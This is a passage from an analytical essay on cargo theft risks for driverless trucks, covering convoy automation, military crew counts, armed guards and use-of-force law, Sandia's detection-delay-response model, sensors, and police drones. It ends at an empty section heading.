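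The objection about predictable routes seems weaker. Trucks with drivers already use the same few highways between the same warehouses, and thieves can follow them from the gate, so it may matter little if thieves can also guess a truck's route by running the carrier's route-planning software. A fixed route also helps the people protecting the load, because any departure from it is a clear warning.

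Freight trains offer a rough comparison, since they follow a predictable route and have nobody near most of the cargo. Rail's share of cargo thefts in the United States rose from 4 to 10 percent in a single year, according to TT Club and BSI. Lemm's company, which moves containers to and from railways and ports, had five thefts in 2021 and 876 in 2024. So organised thieves can learn to exploit unattended freight. But a tenth of the thefts is not obviously a high share, since railways carry roughly a quarter of American freight, measured by weight and distance. Much of that is coal and grain, however, which few thieves want.

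Cameras on a driverless truck may record more of a theft than a frightened driver would remember, but they cannot show where thieves go behind a building or identify an accent. Stealing freight by threatening a driver is robbery, which most countries punish more severely than theft, and some thieves who would never point a gun at anyone might be willing to steal from a truck with nobody in it. Removing the driver could therefore lead to less violence and more theft.

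### Millard-Ball's pedestrians

The transport researcher Adam Millard-Ball analysed a similar weakness in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). The article treats a crossing as a game of chicken between a pedestrian and a car. Each would prefer the other to give way, but a collision is much worse for the pedestrian. Today people usually wait if they are unsure, because the driver may be drunk, distracted or aggressive. Pedestrians know that an automated car drives cautiously, so they can safely step out in front of it. Millard-Ball concluded that this could make cities better for walking, but could also slow automated cars so much that fewer people would want them.

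A simplified version of the pedestrian's choice takes one line. Stepping out is worthwhile if

B > p × C

where B is the benefit of crossing now, p is the chance that the car fails to stop, and C is the cost of being hit. If saving ten seconds is worth five cents and being hit costs the equivalent of $1 million, p has to be below one in 20 million. The benefit is so small that even a slight doubt about the car is enough to keep people on the pavement, and removing that doubt could change their behaviour a great deal.

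A thief's calculation has more terms. Stopping a truck to steal its load is worthwhile if

q × V > p × C + r × F

where V is what the thieves could get for the goods, q is the chance that they get away with them, r is the chance that the police catch them, and F is the cost of the punishment. Automation lowers p, as it does for the pedestrian. But when the goods are worth several hundred thousand dollars, the risk of being run over was probably never the main thing holding thieves back. They are more likely to care about q and r, which depend on how long it takes to get into the trailer and how soon someone arrives.

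Millard-Ball's point that people will learn how a cautious vehicle behaves and take advantage of it also applies to freight theft. But a pedestrian delays a car for only a few seconds and does nothing that police are likely to pursue. A thief needs to keep a truck stopped for much longer, and during that time the truck can call for help and film whoever is standing beside it.

Whether someone can stop a truck by stepping in front of it also depends on its speed. Millard-Ball was writing about city streets, where cars can stop quickly. A loaded truck at 65 mph needs more than 500 feet to stop, so anyone who steps out close in front of it is likely to die however well it is programmed. Trucks are most vulnerable on slow roads, at junctions and near depots. Human drivers brake for people there as well, so automation adds risk only when a human would have recognised a robbery and driven away,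 and nobody knows how often that happens.

### The record so far

There seem to be no reports of thieves attacking a driverless truck under way, but driverless trucks have not covered enough miles for this to be encouraging. American tractor-trailers drive roughly 200 billion miles a year, or 78 million miles for every theft in Overhaul's 2025 count. At that rate, the 440,000 driverless miles that Aurora had covered by June would produce about 0.006 thefts. Even if the true number of thefts were 15 times higher, the expected figure would be below 0.1. A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 200,000 miles a year, would average only one recorded theft every two years, so a clean record through 2027 would not show that driverless trucks are safe from thieves.

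In the best-known theft from a driverless truck company, thieves took two trailers overnight from a PlusAI site in Fremont, California, in September 2026. The theft did not involve a truck driving itself. One trailer carried the chipmaker Nvidia's branding, but each contained about 20,000 pounds of sand, which the company uses to imitate the weight of real freight. The thieves broke open the trailers, found nothing they wanted and abandoned them, according to *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026).

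The headline is misleading, since the thieves took trailers that no automated truck was pulling. The failure was in security at the parking site, and a human-driven fleet could have lost its trailers in the same way. Sensors on a tractor do not protect a trailer parked on its own. Workers noticed the theft only the next morning, and police recovered the trailers that day because a friend of a PlusAI executive happened to see them outside an office in Newark, California.

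A driver and an escort may achieve little against an organised gang, as another Bay Area theft in 2026 shows. Truck News' *Security firm warns of new tactic targeting escort-protected shipments* (2026) describes a truck carrying valuable AI hardware with an escort car. Another vehicle hit the car from behind and forced it to stop, and the truck drove on alone. The escort staff tried repeatedly to make contact but failed. Thieves later took the shipment, and nobody could find the driver. Overhaul suspects that someone arranged the crash to separate the two vehicles, but investigators have not confirmed a link between the crash and the theft.

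The driver may have been a victim or an accomplice. If the thieves threatened or deceived the driver, automating the truck would have protected the driver but might not have saved the load. If the driver was working with them, they would have lost their most useful member. In either case, a company could have programmed the automated truck to raise an alarm and head for a secure site as soon as it lost its escort.

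## Convoys with fewer drivers, and the guards who remain

A truck that loses its escort has nobody nearby to protect it, which is one reason to keep vehicles together. For about twenty years, engineers have worked on leader-follower convoys, in which people drive the first vehicle and the others follow it automatically. Most of the trucks could then have nobody aboard and still have people close by.

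### How the followers follow

A follower has to know where the leader went and how far ahead the next truck is. In a US Army system, the lead truck drops what a project officer described to Army Times as electronic breadcrumbs, which the followers pick up one after another. Perry (2021) explains in *Autonomous Convoys*, a student paper for the Canadian Forces College, that these are GPS positions at regular intervals. The trucks use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to keep their distance and detect obstacles. Another design uses a camera that turns and zooms. The follower works out its distance from the leader's size in the picture, so it needs no GPS and can follow a vehicle that carries no special equipment.

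On highways, linked trucks usually also exchange braking data by radio, which lets them drive closer together. The smallest safe gap is roughly

gap = speed × delay + (follower's braking distance − leader's braking distance)

where the delay is the time between the leader braking and the follower braking. At 65 mph a truck covers 95 feet a second. A human who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 143 feet before braking, while a follower that receives a signal within a tenth of a second travels less than ten. But if the leader can stop in 280 feet and a heavier follower needs 350, the gap has to be 70 feet longer in either case. Operators therefore have good reason to put the truck with the best brakes at the back.

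If the radio link fails, the follower must rely on its own sensors to detect the leader's braking, and must drop back. A military follower that loses GPS will probably stop and try to find the path again, or a driver will have to take over. Perry warns that an army's own electronic countermeasures could accidentally disable the trucks. The camera design avoids this, but dust, smoke or an obstacle can hide the leader, and rough ground can blur the picture.

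A car can also pull into the gap between the trucks. The follower then has to slow down until the car leaves, and speed up to rejoin the leader. The truck maker Daimler gave this as one reason for abandoning its work on linked trucks in 2019. Driving in another truck's slipstream saved less fuel than Daimler had expected, and every interruption reduced the saving further. A thief could also merge in front of a follower carrying a valuable load and brake to separate it from the people protecting it.

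The Army's follower trucks copied the lead truck and would not stop at a stop sign on their own, according to Army Times. The last truck might therefore enter a junction well after the lead driver had checked that it was clear.

### Convoys on commercial highways

The Pittsburgh startup Locomation built its business on having a person drive the lead truck. Its chief executive described the plan in *Who's Driving Driverless Trucks?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Two drivers would each take a truck onto the highway, where the second truck would start following the first automatically, so its driver could go off duty and sleep. The drivers would swap places at the end of the shift, and each truck would always have a person in it. For round trips of about 500 miles, the company envisioned one driver in the lead truck and nobody in the second.

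In February 2023 Locomation laid off most of its staff and was winding down, according to Transport Topics' *Locomation*. The chief executive denied that it was closing and told Lockridge (2023), in *Locomation*, that the cuts had mostly affected non-engineering staff and that the company still regularly ran 200-mile convoys. The companies that have since put driverless trucks on Texas highways did so without a human-driven lead truck.

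A public project on Interstate 70 between Columbus, Ohio, and Indianapolis has kept a driver in both trucks. The lead driver controls the speed and direction of the second truck, but a professional driver stays behind its wheel throughout, according to *Ohio and Indiana Deploy Partially Automated Trucks on I-70*. The carrier, EASE Logistics, lists this as an advantage because it preserves drivers' jobs and keeps a person in control (*I-70 Truck Automation Corridor*). CDLLife's *Automated platooning semi trucks achieved 2,700 miles as part of I-70 project* (2025) reports that the pair covered more than 2,700 miles while linked and made nearly 50 deliveries between April and August 2025. If each trip carried two loads, the trucks were linked for roughly 110 miles of the 175-mile run on average. They used less fuel, but the project saved no labour because each truck still had a driver.

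### The Army's trucks

The US Army had a stronger reason to take drivers out of its trucks, because roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan had made driving supply trucks one of the more dangerous jobs in those wars. An early self-driving kit made by Lockheed Martin covered more than 55,000 test miles at two bases, according to Defence Blog's *Lockheed Martin autonomous driving system tops 55,000 miles in extended Army testing*. A company director said soldiers liked the kit because it let them concentrate on soldiering rather than driving.

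The Army started its own leader-follower programme in 2017 and later equipped 60 trucks of a transport company at Fort Polk, Louisiana. *The Future is now at JRTC* (Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton, 2021) reports that one truck could lead four others and that the goal was nine by the 2030s. By the autumn of 2021 the convoys had covered at least 2,000 miles that the Army called unmanned, although soldiers rode along. The tests therefore provided some evidence about how the trucks drive, but very little about what happens to a truck with nobody aboard.

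Johnson and colleagues expected six transport companies to have the equipment on all their trucks. Instead, the Army ended the programme in 2023, paid to convert the trucks back into ordinary ones, and looked for a commercial product (Breaking Defense, *Army closing down ‘leader-follower’ robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions*, 2023).

The successor is the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System, or ATV-S. In December 2023, three companies received $14.8 million in total to build four prototypes each (Higgins, *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System*, 2023). The Army has since chosen one of them, Carnegie Robotics, and wants to give prototypes to a unit by the middle of fiscal year 2027, around spring 2027 (Defense Daily, *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*). The project manager, Kyle Bruner, had given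 fiscal 2026 as the target in a February 2024 briefing. In May 2026 the Army announced that it intended to award a ten-year production contract (MySetAside, *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)*, 2026). The trucks are meant to move in convoy, follow routes planned in advance and let a soldier drive them remotely.

A general told a conference in 2025 that truck companies should be able to sustain 50 percent more deliveries with the system (Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping* (2025)). No published trial seems to confirm this figure. The gain would plausibly come from not having to wait for crews to rest, since convoys can last up to 17 hours and the trucks can go out again with a fresh lead crew while the first one sleeps.

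Soldiers have also tried such trucks on public highways in Saudi Arabia, with one leader and up to three followers. In *Autonomous Vehicles Showcase U.S. Army Innovation at Native Fury 2024* (Black, 2024), the convoy commander says the system "enhances but does not replace" the truck's operator. A flashing amber light on each truck shows that it is carrying out automated commands. This helps the soldiers working around it, but on a hostile road the light would also show an attacker which trucks were driving themselves.

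Automation can replace the driver more completely inside a military base, where the fence and gate guards already provide protection. In November 2026 the Army began preparing commercial self-driving cars and vans to carry soldiers and supplies around Fort Benning, Georgia, so that other soldiers no longer have to drive them (Nieberg, 2026, *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas*).

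### Counting the people in a column

The Army's convoy trucks carried no weapons, and soldiers provided the security. The U.S. Army briefing *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (February 2026) also separates transport from security. It lists automated convoys under supply and robotic sentries, which watch an area and send alerts, under protection.

A convoy of five supply trucks and two armoured escort vehicles would have a crew of 16, including seven drivers. Johnson and colleagues give each truck a driver and a truck commander, who is in charge of the vehicle. Each escort vehicle also has a gunner.

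| Role | Every vehicle crewed | Four following trucks empty | No drivers, guards kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Vehicle commanders | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Gunners | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 8 | 4 |

In the third arrangement, the two escort vehicles also drive themselves, but each still carries a commander and a gunner. Automation removes all seven drivers and the five commanders who rode in the trucks.

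A civilian convoy would start with fewer people. Five trucks with one driver each and two escort cars with two guards each would carry nine. Removing the drivers from the four following trucks would leave five people, four of them guards. If the escort cars also drove themselves, the guard at the wheel of each could watch the surroundings instead.

The research organisation RAND estimated the effect for the Army and summarised its study in *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020). With one soldier in each automated follower, ready to take over, 28 percent fewer soldiers would be at risk. With empty followers the reduction would be 37 percent, and with full automation 78 percent. The corresponding reductions for the five-truck column are 25, 50 and 75 percent. The middle figures differ most, and spare drivers may explain why. Perry, who draws on the full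 study, notes that when a follower gets stuck, a driver has to get out of an armoured vehicle and take the wheel. If the column carried two spare drivers, it would have ten people instead of eight, and the reduction would be 37.5 percent.

These reductions also assume that the soldiers who no longer drive stay at the base. Johnson and colleagues write that the technology is not meant to shrink transport companies, and that soldiers could crew escort vehicles instead. C4ISRNET's *Oshkosh robot trucks could roll out to the Army by 2020* (2018) similarly suggests that emptying the cabs of a seven-truck convoy would free 14 to 21 soldiers to ride in vehicles that can better withstand a bomb. In the five-truck column, the eight soldiers from the followers could crew two more escort vehicles, with two people left over. The convoy would then have 14 people on the road, two fewer than before, but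 12 of them would be in better-armoured vehicles and the column would have four gunners.

### What the drivers also did

If the freed soldiers stay at the base, the convoy loses lookouts as well as drivers. In a fully crewed column, every truck has two people who might spot freshly dug earth at the roadside or a man on a roof with a phone. Cameras on an empty truck can film the same things, but someone in a crewed vehicle has to watch the video while doing another job.

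Drivers also tighten straps, change wheels and judge whether a leaking hose will last another 20 miles. In the column with four people, two would have to get out of the armoured vehicles to change a wheel, leaving only two on watch. An army could send a recovery team with the convoy, but its members would also be at risk.

Truck crews carry rifles and can shoot back in an ambush, although they are less well protected than a gunner in an armoured vehicle. They also know when to stop obeying traffic rules. Perry points out that an automated truck would have to distinguish an ordinary obstacle, where it should stop, from an ambush, where it should push through. If it confused the two, it could kill a civilian or stop the convoy where the attackers want it.

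RAND's researchers considered the halted follower a serious weakness, because a truck that cannot get past an obstacle leaves the whole convoy vulnerable. They therefore recommended starting with one soldier in each follower, who can take over immediately but spends the whole trip in an unarmoured cab. A spare driver is exposed only if something goes wrong. Which arrangement is safer depends on how often followers get stuck, and the Army does not seem to have published that figure for either of its programmes. An empty truck has a clear advantage in an ambush, because the others can abandon it without leaving anyone behind.

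### Escorts for freight and cash

Private escorts do much of the same work with fewer people and less legal right to shoot. A company that moves electronics or medicines may hire one or two guards to drive behind the truck. The guards look for vehicles that have followed the truck from the warehouse, keep strangers away from the trailer when it stops, and call the police. Most of this work is noticing, judging and deterring, which unarmed guards can do. An armed guard can also resist a robber, and may add some deterrence because thieves cannot know beforehand whether the guard will shoot.

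Cash vans also need people to carry the money between the van and the shop or bank, and a crew is easiest to rob during that walk. Typically one person carries the cash, another may keep watch, and the driver stays in the locked vehicle. An automated van could do without the driver, but then nobody inside could decide whether to open the door for a colleague held at gunpoint.

The best-known evidence that armed guards work comes from shipping. American officials reported in 2012 that Somali pirates had not hijacked any ship with an armed security team on board. Naval patrols and barbed wire along the decks also helped, and pirates could attack unguarded ships instead. Guards on a ship can also often see an attacker approaching for several minutes, while guards on a truck may have a few seconds.

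In South Africa, nearly every target worth robbing has armed guards, but they evidently do not deter every robber. Police there recorded 152 cash-in-transit robberies in the year to March 2017, 238 the next year and 183 the year after. Gangs typically ram the armoured van off the road with a heavy car, threaten the guards with rifles and open the vault with explosives. The guards can be killed or wounded in the attack. The police figures cover only robberies, not all trips, so they do not show how often a guarded van gets through safely or how many more attacks there would be without guards.

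The evidence for freight is even thinner. Companies hire escorts for their most valuable loads, which thieves are already most likely to target, so a simple comparison with unescorted trucks could make escorts look useless even if they prevented many thefts. A freight insurer could instead compare escorted and unescorted loads of similar value on the same routes. The Bay Area shipment disappeared after a crash stopped its escort car, which at least shows that guards in a separate vehicle can protect a truck only while they stay with it.

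Driving and guarding are also harder to separate during an attack than one would assume from the five-truck count. In a 2021 recording from Pretoria, gunmen fired at an armoured vehicle and tried to force it off the road. The driver swerved, accelerated and rammed their cars while a colleague beside him held a rifle, and the attackers gave up. An automated driving system might have driven more precisely, but its makers design it to avoid collisions. A company that wanted it to ram an attacker would be programming it to use force, and would need to know when the law allows that.

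### Who may decide to use force

An American security guard generally has no more right to shoot someone than any other citizen. In most states, guards may use deadly force only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent death or serious injury, so theft alone does not justify it. Texas also allows deadly force to protect property in some circumstances, including against certain thefts at night.

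Each part of that test depends on what the guard believed at that moment, such as whether a man was reaching for a gun or a phone, or whether the guard could drive away. A guard who gets this wrong can go to prison, and the employer may have to pay damages. A device that fired by itself would have no belief for a court to examine, so the court would look instead at the people who installed it.

American courts dealt with a simple version of such a device in *Katko v. Briney* (1971). The owners of an empty farmhouse in Iowa had tied a shotgun to a bedroom door so that it would fire when someone opened the door. The shot hit a man who had come to steal old bottles and jars. The state's supreme court upheld a $30,000 award to the thief because owners may not use a mechanical device to do what they would have no right to do in person.

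When nobody is in a truck, a thief who breaks into it usually threatens nobody's life, so in most states the main legal reason for deadly force disappears. That remains true even if a modern system could recognise a weapon, which a shotgun triggered by a string cannot, or if a guard in a control room decides whether to fire. Guards on board may shoot to save themselves or each other, so their presence is part of what makes armed protection lawful. A company that removes everyone from a truck therefore loses most of the grounds for arming it and has to rely on locks, alarms and the police.

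Soldiers at war have wider powers and may attack enemy fighters without waiting for an immediate threat, even to protect an empty truck. But they may not target civilians, and must call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. On a supply route where farmers and fighters drive the same kinds of pickups, following these rules requires soldiers to judge people's intentions as well as see them clearly.

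The 2023 revision of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not require a person to approve every shot or to be near the weapon. It exempted some weapons that defend driverless vehicles from an extra review by senior officials if an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets, not people.

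An army could therefore leave the decision to fire with a person but move that person somewhere safer. Gunners in many American armoured vehicles already fire from inside, using a screen and a joystick, instead of standing in an open hatch. Moving them to another vehicle or back to the base would make them safer still, but they would then depend on a data link, which an enemy would try to jam at the start of an ambush.

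## Sensors, alarms and drones in place of guards

Engineers who protect nuclear sites have a standard test for whether locks, alarms and a distant response force are enough. It mainly checks whether someone can reach the thieves before they finish, and it applies equally well to a driverless truck full of laptops.

### Detection, delay and response

*Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a training course from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, divides protection into detection, delay and response. Detection requires a sensor to raise an alarm and someone to check that it is real and tell the responders. Delay is the time that locks, barriers or immobilisers hold up an intruder after detection. If a lock holds up a thief for ten minutes before anyone notices, those minutes don't count because no responders are on the way yet.

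Responders interrupt a theft only if

remaining delay time > response time

Response time includes checking the alarm as well as travelling. If control room staff take five minutes to look at a video, they could lose a load that a nearby patrol would have saved.

Engineers call the chance of stopping the intruder in time the probability of interruption. For a single sensor, the formula in *EASI Model*, an appendix to Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook on physical protection, amounts to

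P(I) = P(D) × P(C) × P(R)

where P(D) is the chance that the sensor detects the intruder, P(C) is the chance that the message gets through, and P(R) is the chance that the responders, once alerted, arrive in time. If an intruder has to pass several sensors, the formula becomes

P(I) = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₖ)

where each P is one sensor's chance of detection. It includes only the sensors that the intruder passes while responders still have time to arrive.

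In Sandia's worked example, an intruder who wants to destroy a pump has to get through a fence, an outer door, a wall and an inner door. Guards need 120 seconds to respond. The intruder needs another 224 seconds after getting through the outer door, but only 104 after getting through the wall, so guards can arrive in time only if the sensor on the fence or the outer door detects the intruder. The sensor on the inner door detects the intruder 90 percent of the time, but too late for the guards to respond. The fence sensor detects the intruder 10 percent of the time and the outer door sensor 60 percent, so the probability of interruption is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.64.

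Sandia then cuts the guards' arrival time to 40 seconds, lengthens the time needed to destroy the pump from 20 seconds to 50, and raises the outer door sensor's detection rate to 90 percent. Together these changes raise the probability to 0.997, but any one of them alone would raise it to about 0.9. The extra 30 seconds at the pump help as much as cutting the guards' arrival time by two-thirds, since either change gives the guards time to act on an alarm from the wall.

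Responders who arrive must also be able to stop the intruders. Sandia multiplies the probability of interruption by the responders' chance of success, which may be low for one unarmed guard facing a gang.

### Eight minutes against fifteen

Suppose thieves set off an alarm as they start breaking into a parked trailer, and need eight more minutes to finish the theft. Police who take 15 minutes to arrive are seven minutes too late. A drone that arrives after four minutes can film the second half of the theft, but the thieves still leave with the goods.

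Actual times vary, and the EASI method allows for this by treating both as bell curves. If the delay has a standard deviation of two minutes and the police response one of four, the chance that the police arrive first is

P(R) = Φ((8 − 15) ÷ √(2² + 4²)) ≈ 0.06

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. With a sensor that works 90 percent of the time and a message that gets through 95 percent of the time, the probability of interruption is about 5 percent. A perfect sensor and a perfect connection would raise it only to 6 percent. If stronger locks extended the delay to 20 minutes, it would be 74 percent, even with the original sensor. A company that improves only its sensors will mostly get more reliable news of thefts it cannot stop.

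A small delay can also change the result sharply. In another of Sandia's examples, the probability of interruption is 60 percent if guards need six minutes to respond and zero if they need seven, because the intruder has only six and a half minutes of work left after the first useful alarm. The time help takes to reach a truck changes as it travels, so the same trailer could be well protected beside a police station in Dallas and almost unprotected an hour later. The company could plan for trucks to wait only where help is close.

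### Sensors, trackers and locks

Door sensors detect when someone opens the trailer, and sensors inside can detect movement, light or a change in weight. Neither type can distinguish a thief from a warehouse worker unless the system also has data on where the truck should be and who may open it. They are also of little use against theft by deception, because the doors open at the expected times.

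Manufacturers don't seem to publish false alarm rates for sensors on moving trailers, which makes their products hard to compare. Even a low rate could be a problem, because thefts are rare. Suppose each truck in a fleet of 200 produces one false alarm per 1,000 hours. The control room would receive nearly five a day, or about 1,750 a year. At the rate of theft in Overhaul's figures, the fleet would have one recorded theft every two years, so staff would see about 3,500 false alarms for each real one. If the true number of thefts were 15 times higher, they would still see more than 200 false alarms for each real one.

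Staff and police may stop taking alarms seriously when so many are false. American police have long found that the great majority of burglar alarms are false, and some departments will not send an officer until someone confirms a break-in. A camera in the trailer can be more useful than another sensor because it lets a remote worker confirm a theft in seconds.

Trackers hidden in the trailer or among the goods give the police more time to find stolen goods before someone unpacks and sells them, but they do not delay the thieves. If a tracker had reported movement during the night, the search for PlusAI's stolen trailers could have started hours earlier. But trackers can lose their signal inside buildings or in areas with poor coverage, and their batteries run down. A tracker on the trailer also cannot locate goods that have been moved to another vehicle.

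Immobilisers stop thieves from driving the truck away. On the nuclear transporters that Sandia describes, the crew can bring the vehicle to a controlled stop from the cab or from an escort car, and a timer can release it later. For a driverless truck, someone in a control room could do the same. But an immobiliser on the tractor does not protect goods that thieves can unload on the spot.

Stopping the truck can also be the wrong choice, because a moving truck may be able to drive away from thieves. A false alarm or a hacker could stop it in fast traffic. The *Autonomous Ground Vehicle Security Guide*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers attacks on a vehicle's computers that have physical effects like this. It would be safer to let the immobiliser keep a parked truck from starting, but require a person's approval before it stops a moving one.

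Reinforced trailers delay thieves longer. Sandia recommends a vault with thick layered walls, strong doors and a lock that opens only when two people enter their codes, which also makes it harder for one dishonest employee to help thieves. A vault like that would be too heavy and expensive for most freight. American trucks may generally weigh no more than 80,000 pounds, which leaves about 45,000 for cargo, so 2,000 pounds of extra steel would cut the payload of a heavy load such as canned food by more than 4 percent. Electronics and medicines, the goods thieves want most, often fill a trailer before they reach the weight limit, so the extra steel may displace little of that cargo.

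| Device | Contribution | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Door or cargo sensor | Detects entry | False alarms; no use if the thief has convincing paperwork |
| Covert tracker | Helps to recover the load | Loss of signal; goods moved to another vehicle |
| Camera with a remote viewer | Confirms an alarm; may deter | Needs a data link and someone free to look |
| Immobiliser | Delays theft of the whole truck | Does not stop unloading; dangerous if it acts in traffic |
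| Reinforced trailer | Delays entry | Weight and cost; useless if the door is open |
| Drone | Confirms an alarm; can follow thieves | Range and weather; cannot detain anyone |

### Police drones at emergency calls

Drones have become a common way to get a camera to an emergency quickly. The Criminal Justice Technology Testing and Evaluation Center's *Drone as First Responder* describes the usual arrangement, in which police place drones around a city and launch them from a command centre when a call comes in. Specialised operators control the drones and report what they see, often before an officer arrives.

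The American programme with the longest record is in Chula Vista, a California city near the Mexican border. The Chula Vista Police Department (2026) has run it since 2018 and announced in May that it had passed 25,000 missions. The news site DroneXL (2026) reports an average response time of 97 seconds, but only for the 17,170 calls on which the drone arrived before the officers. Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025) gives an average of four to five minutes for the city's drones on emergency calls, compared with six to nine for officers, so a freight company that planned around 97 seconds would be too optimistic.

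Officers did not have to go to 4,629 of the calls, nearly a fifth, because the drone resolved the call or showed that there was nothing to respond to. This may be the most useful result for freight, because a drone that checks alarms at a truck stop could save the police many wasted trips and make them more willing to hurry to real thefts. The drones also contributed to 4,138 arrests, though a person on the ground still had to make each one.

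Results from other places are encouraging but less detailed. Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, studied the programme in Montgomery County, Maryland, and found that drones often arrived before the police had dispatched a patrol. Response times also improved on calls without a drone, which suggests that the programme freed officers for other work, although another change at the same time may explain the improvement. In *Trial Phoenix*, Coles (2026) registered a San Francisco study in April that should give clearer evidence because it compares a district that uses drones with one that does not.

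A trial of police drones in Oceanside, California, halved response times for the most urgent calls, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026). If the police counted a drone's arrival as a response, officers may not have arrived any sooner. Tucson, Arizona, expects its new drones to arrive in two to three minutes, according to FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites a study in the medical journal *Resuscitation* that found a smaller gain. Drones arrived first at 90 percent of emergencies, and their median time was 3 minutes 49 seconds, compared with 5 minutes 51 seconds for emergency responders.

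In the eight-minute theft, those two minutes could determine whether the police know which way the thieves went. A drone that arrives after four minutes can read the van's number plate and follow it through city streets until a patrol car catches up. The thieves would still get away from the trailer, but the police might recover the goods.

### Could a drone escort a truck?

Most police drones are small battery-powered aircraft with several rotors. They typically fly for 30 to 40 minutes at up to about 45 mph, so a drone can reach a place three miles away in four minutes and stay there for a little over 20 minutes, allowing for the flight back and a battery reserve. A 20 mph headwind would cut its ground speed to 25 mph and lengthen the outward flight to more than seven minutes. In the eight-minute theft, the drone would then arrive as the thieves were leaving.

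Rain, fog, ice and strong wind can ground a drone. The US Justice Department's COPS Office notes that Chula Vista's mild weather allows flights on more days than in other places. The city also covers only about 52 square miles. For both reasons, its results are of little use in predicting how drones would perform over a highway in a Texas thunderstorm.

A drone like this is too slow to escort a truck on the highway, so the operator would have to station drones along the road. It would need one every six miles, or about 40 for the 240-mile route between Dallas and Houston, to reach any point within four minutes in calm weather. NationGraph's *A Police Drone Can Reach a 911 Call in 64 Seconds* reports that Los Angeles approved $3.9 million to deploy 24 drones, or about $162,500 each. At that price, covering the highway would cost $6.5 million before wages and replacements, though this estimate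 is rough because the city's money may pay for more than the drones. A single carrier with 200 trucks would hardly spend that much to prevent so few thefts. A toll road operator or a group of carriers could share the cost, and other drivers would benefit if the drones also flew to crashes.

A company would also need permission, because most commercial operators in the United States must keep their drone in sight, either themselves or through observers, unless they obtain an individual waiver (CSIS, *Beyond Line of Sight*). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) simplified waivers for public safety agencies in April 2025, and more than 1,000 agencies had one by February 2026 (Lipton, 2026, *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country*). Lipton sees this as an expansion of surveillance into places that officers on patrol do not usually see. The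 same objection would apply to a private drone that flies over people's gardens on its way to a truck.

The FAA proposed a rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight in August 2025. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the agency has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version, which had been under White House review since July. One disputed provision would require some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. If the rule takes effect roughly as proposed, companies will be able to station drones along a route without requesting a waiver each time.

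A drone can legally do much less than a guard. Federal law forbids operators to arm a drone with a dangerous weapon without FAA permission, and a company that used one to ram a thief could face criminal charges. Current rules also restrict sustained flight over moving vehicles, so an escort drone would have to fly beside the road. It can film, shine a light, broadcast a warning and follow a suspect, subject to state privacy laws.

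Drones are more promising in yards, where distances are short, the company controls the land, and a worker on site can often keep the aircraft in view. Warehouses also accounted for far more of the thefts Overhaul recorded than truck stops did. Security companies already sell drones that patrol such sites from a charging dock, but there seem to be no independent figures on how many thefts they prevent. A logistics company with several similar yards could find out by putting drones at half of them, chosen at random, and comparing losses over a year or two.

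### How well cameras and guards deter crime

Researchers have studied fixed cameras for much longer than drones. The largest review, led by the criminologist Eric Piza, pooled 76 studies of cameras in public places and found that crime fell by 13 percent on average, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought* (2018). The largest and most consistent reductions were in car parks, which is encouraging for truck stops, where thieves also look for unattended vehicles. However, vehicles in a car park are stationary, and thieves can see the cameras before choosing a vehicle.

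The evidence from moving vehicles and stations is weaker. According to the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, none of the four studies of cameras on public transport found a statistically significant effect, though the reviewers thought the samples may have been too small. The college also reports that cameras worked better when someone watched them live and could act on what they saw. A camera that only records would therefore probably do little for a carrier, but watching every truck live would take a large staff. Alarms that bring up the right video could provide some of the benefit of live viewing with far fewer people.

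Cameras also prevented more crime when combined with other measures, including security guards, according to McMaster Optimal Aging Portal's *CCTV surveillance found to be a key tool in crime prevention*. This suggests cameras are more a tool for guards than a replacement for them. But the studies mostly compared places with and without cameras, so they do not show what happens when a company installs cameras and dismisses its guards.

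Randomised trials on railways provide some of the best evidence on guards. In South West England, researchers randomly chose which train stations would get extra patrols by unarmed security staff over six months. Those stations received 41 percent more patrol visits than the others, and victims reported 16 percent fewer crimes. This reduction is close to the average for cameras, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the trial added patrols at stations that already had some, while most of the camera studies measured the effect of installing cameras where there had been none.

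Deterrence can continue after a guard or officer leaves. Ariel et al. (2020) tested police patrols on London Underground platforms with a history of trouble. Officers made 23,272 visits in 26 weeks, and calls to the police from those platforms fell by 21 percent compared with similar platforms that had no patrols. About 97 percent of the reduction came while no officer was there. Ariel et al. found no sign that the trouble had moved to nearby places.

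This suggests that a patrol visiting ten truck stops each night might prevent more theft than ten guards who each sit in one truck, because a guard in a cab mainly protects that load, while a patrol makes thieves unsure about the whole site. But patrols may work less well at truck stops than they did in London. London's officers could arrest people, which private guards can do only within narrow limits. People who use the same platform every day also have many chances to notice a patrol, whereas a gang from another state that follows a truck to an unfamiliar stop would not know that a patrol had visited the night before.

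### Where the response force goes

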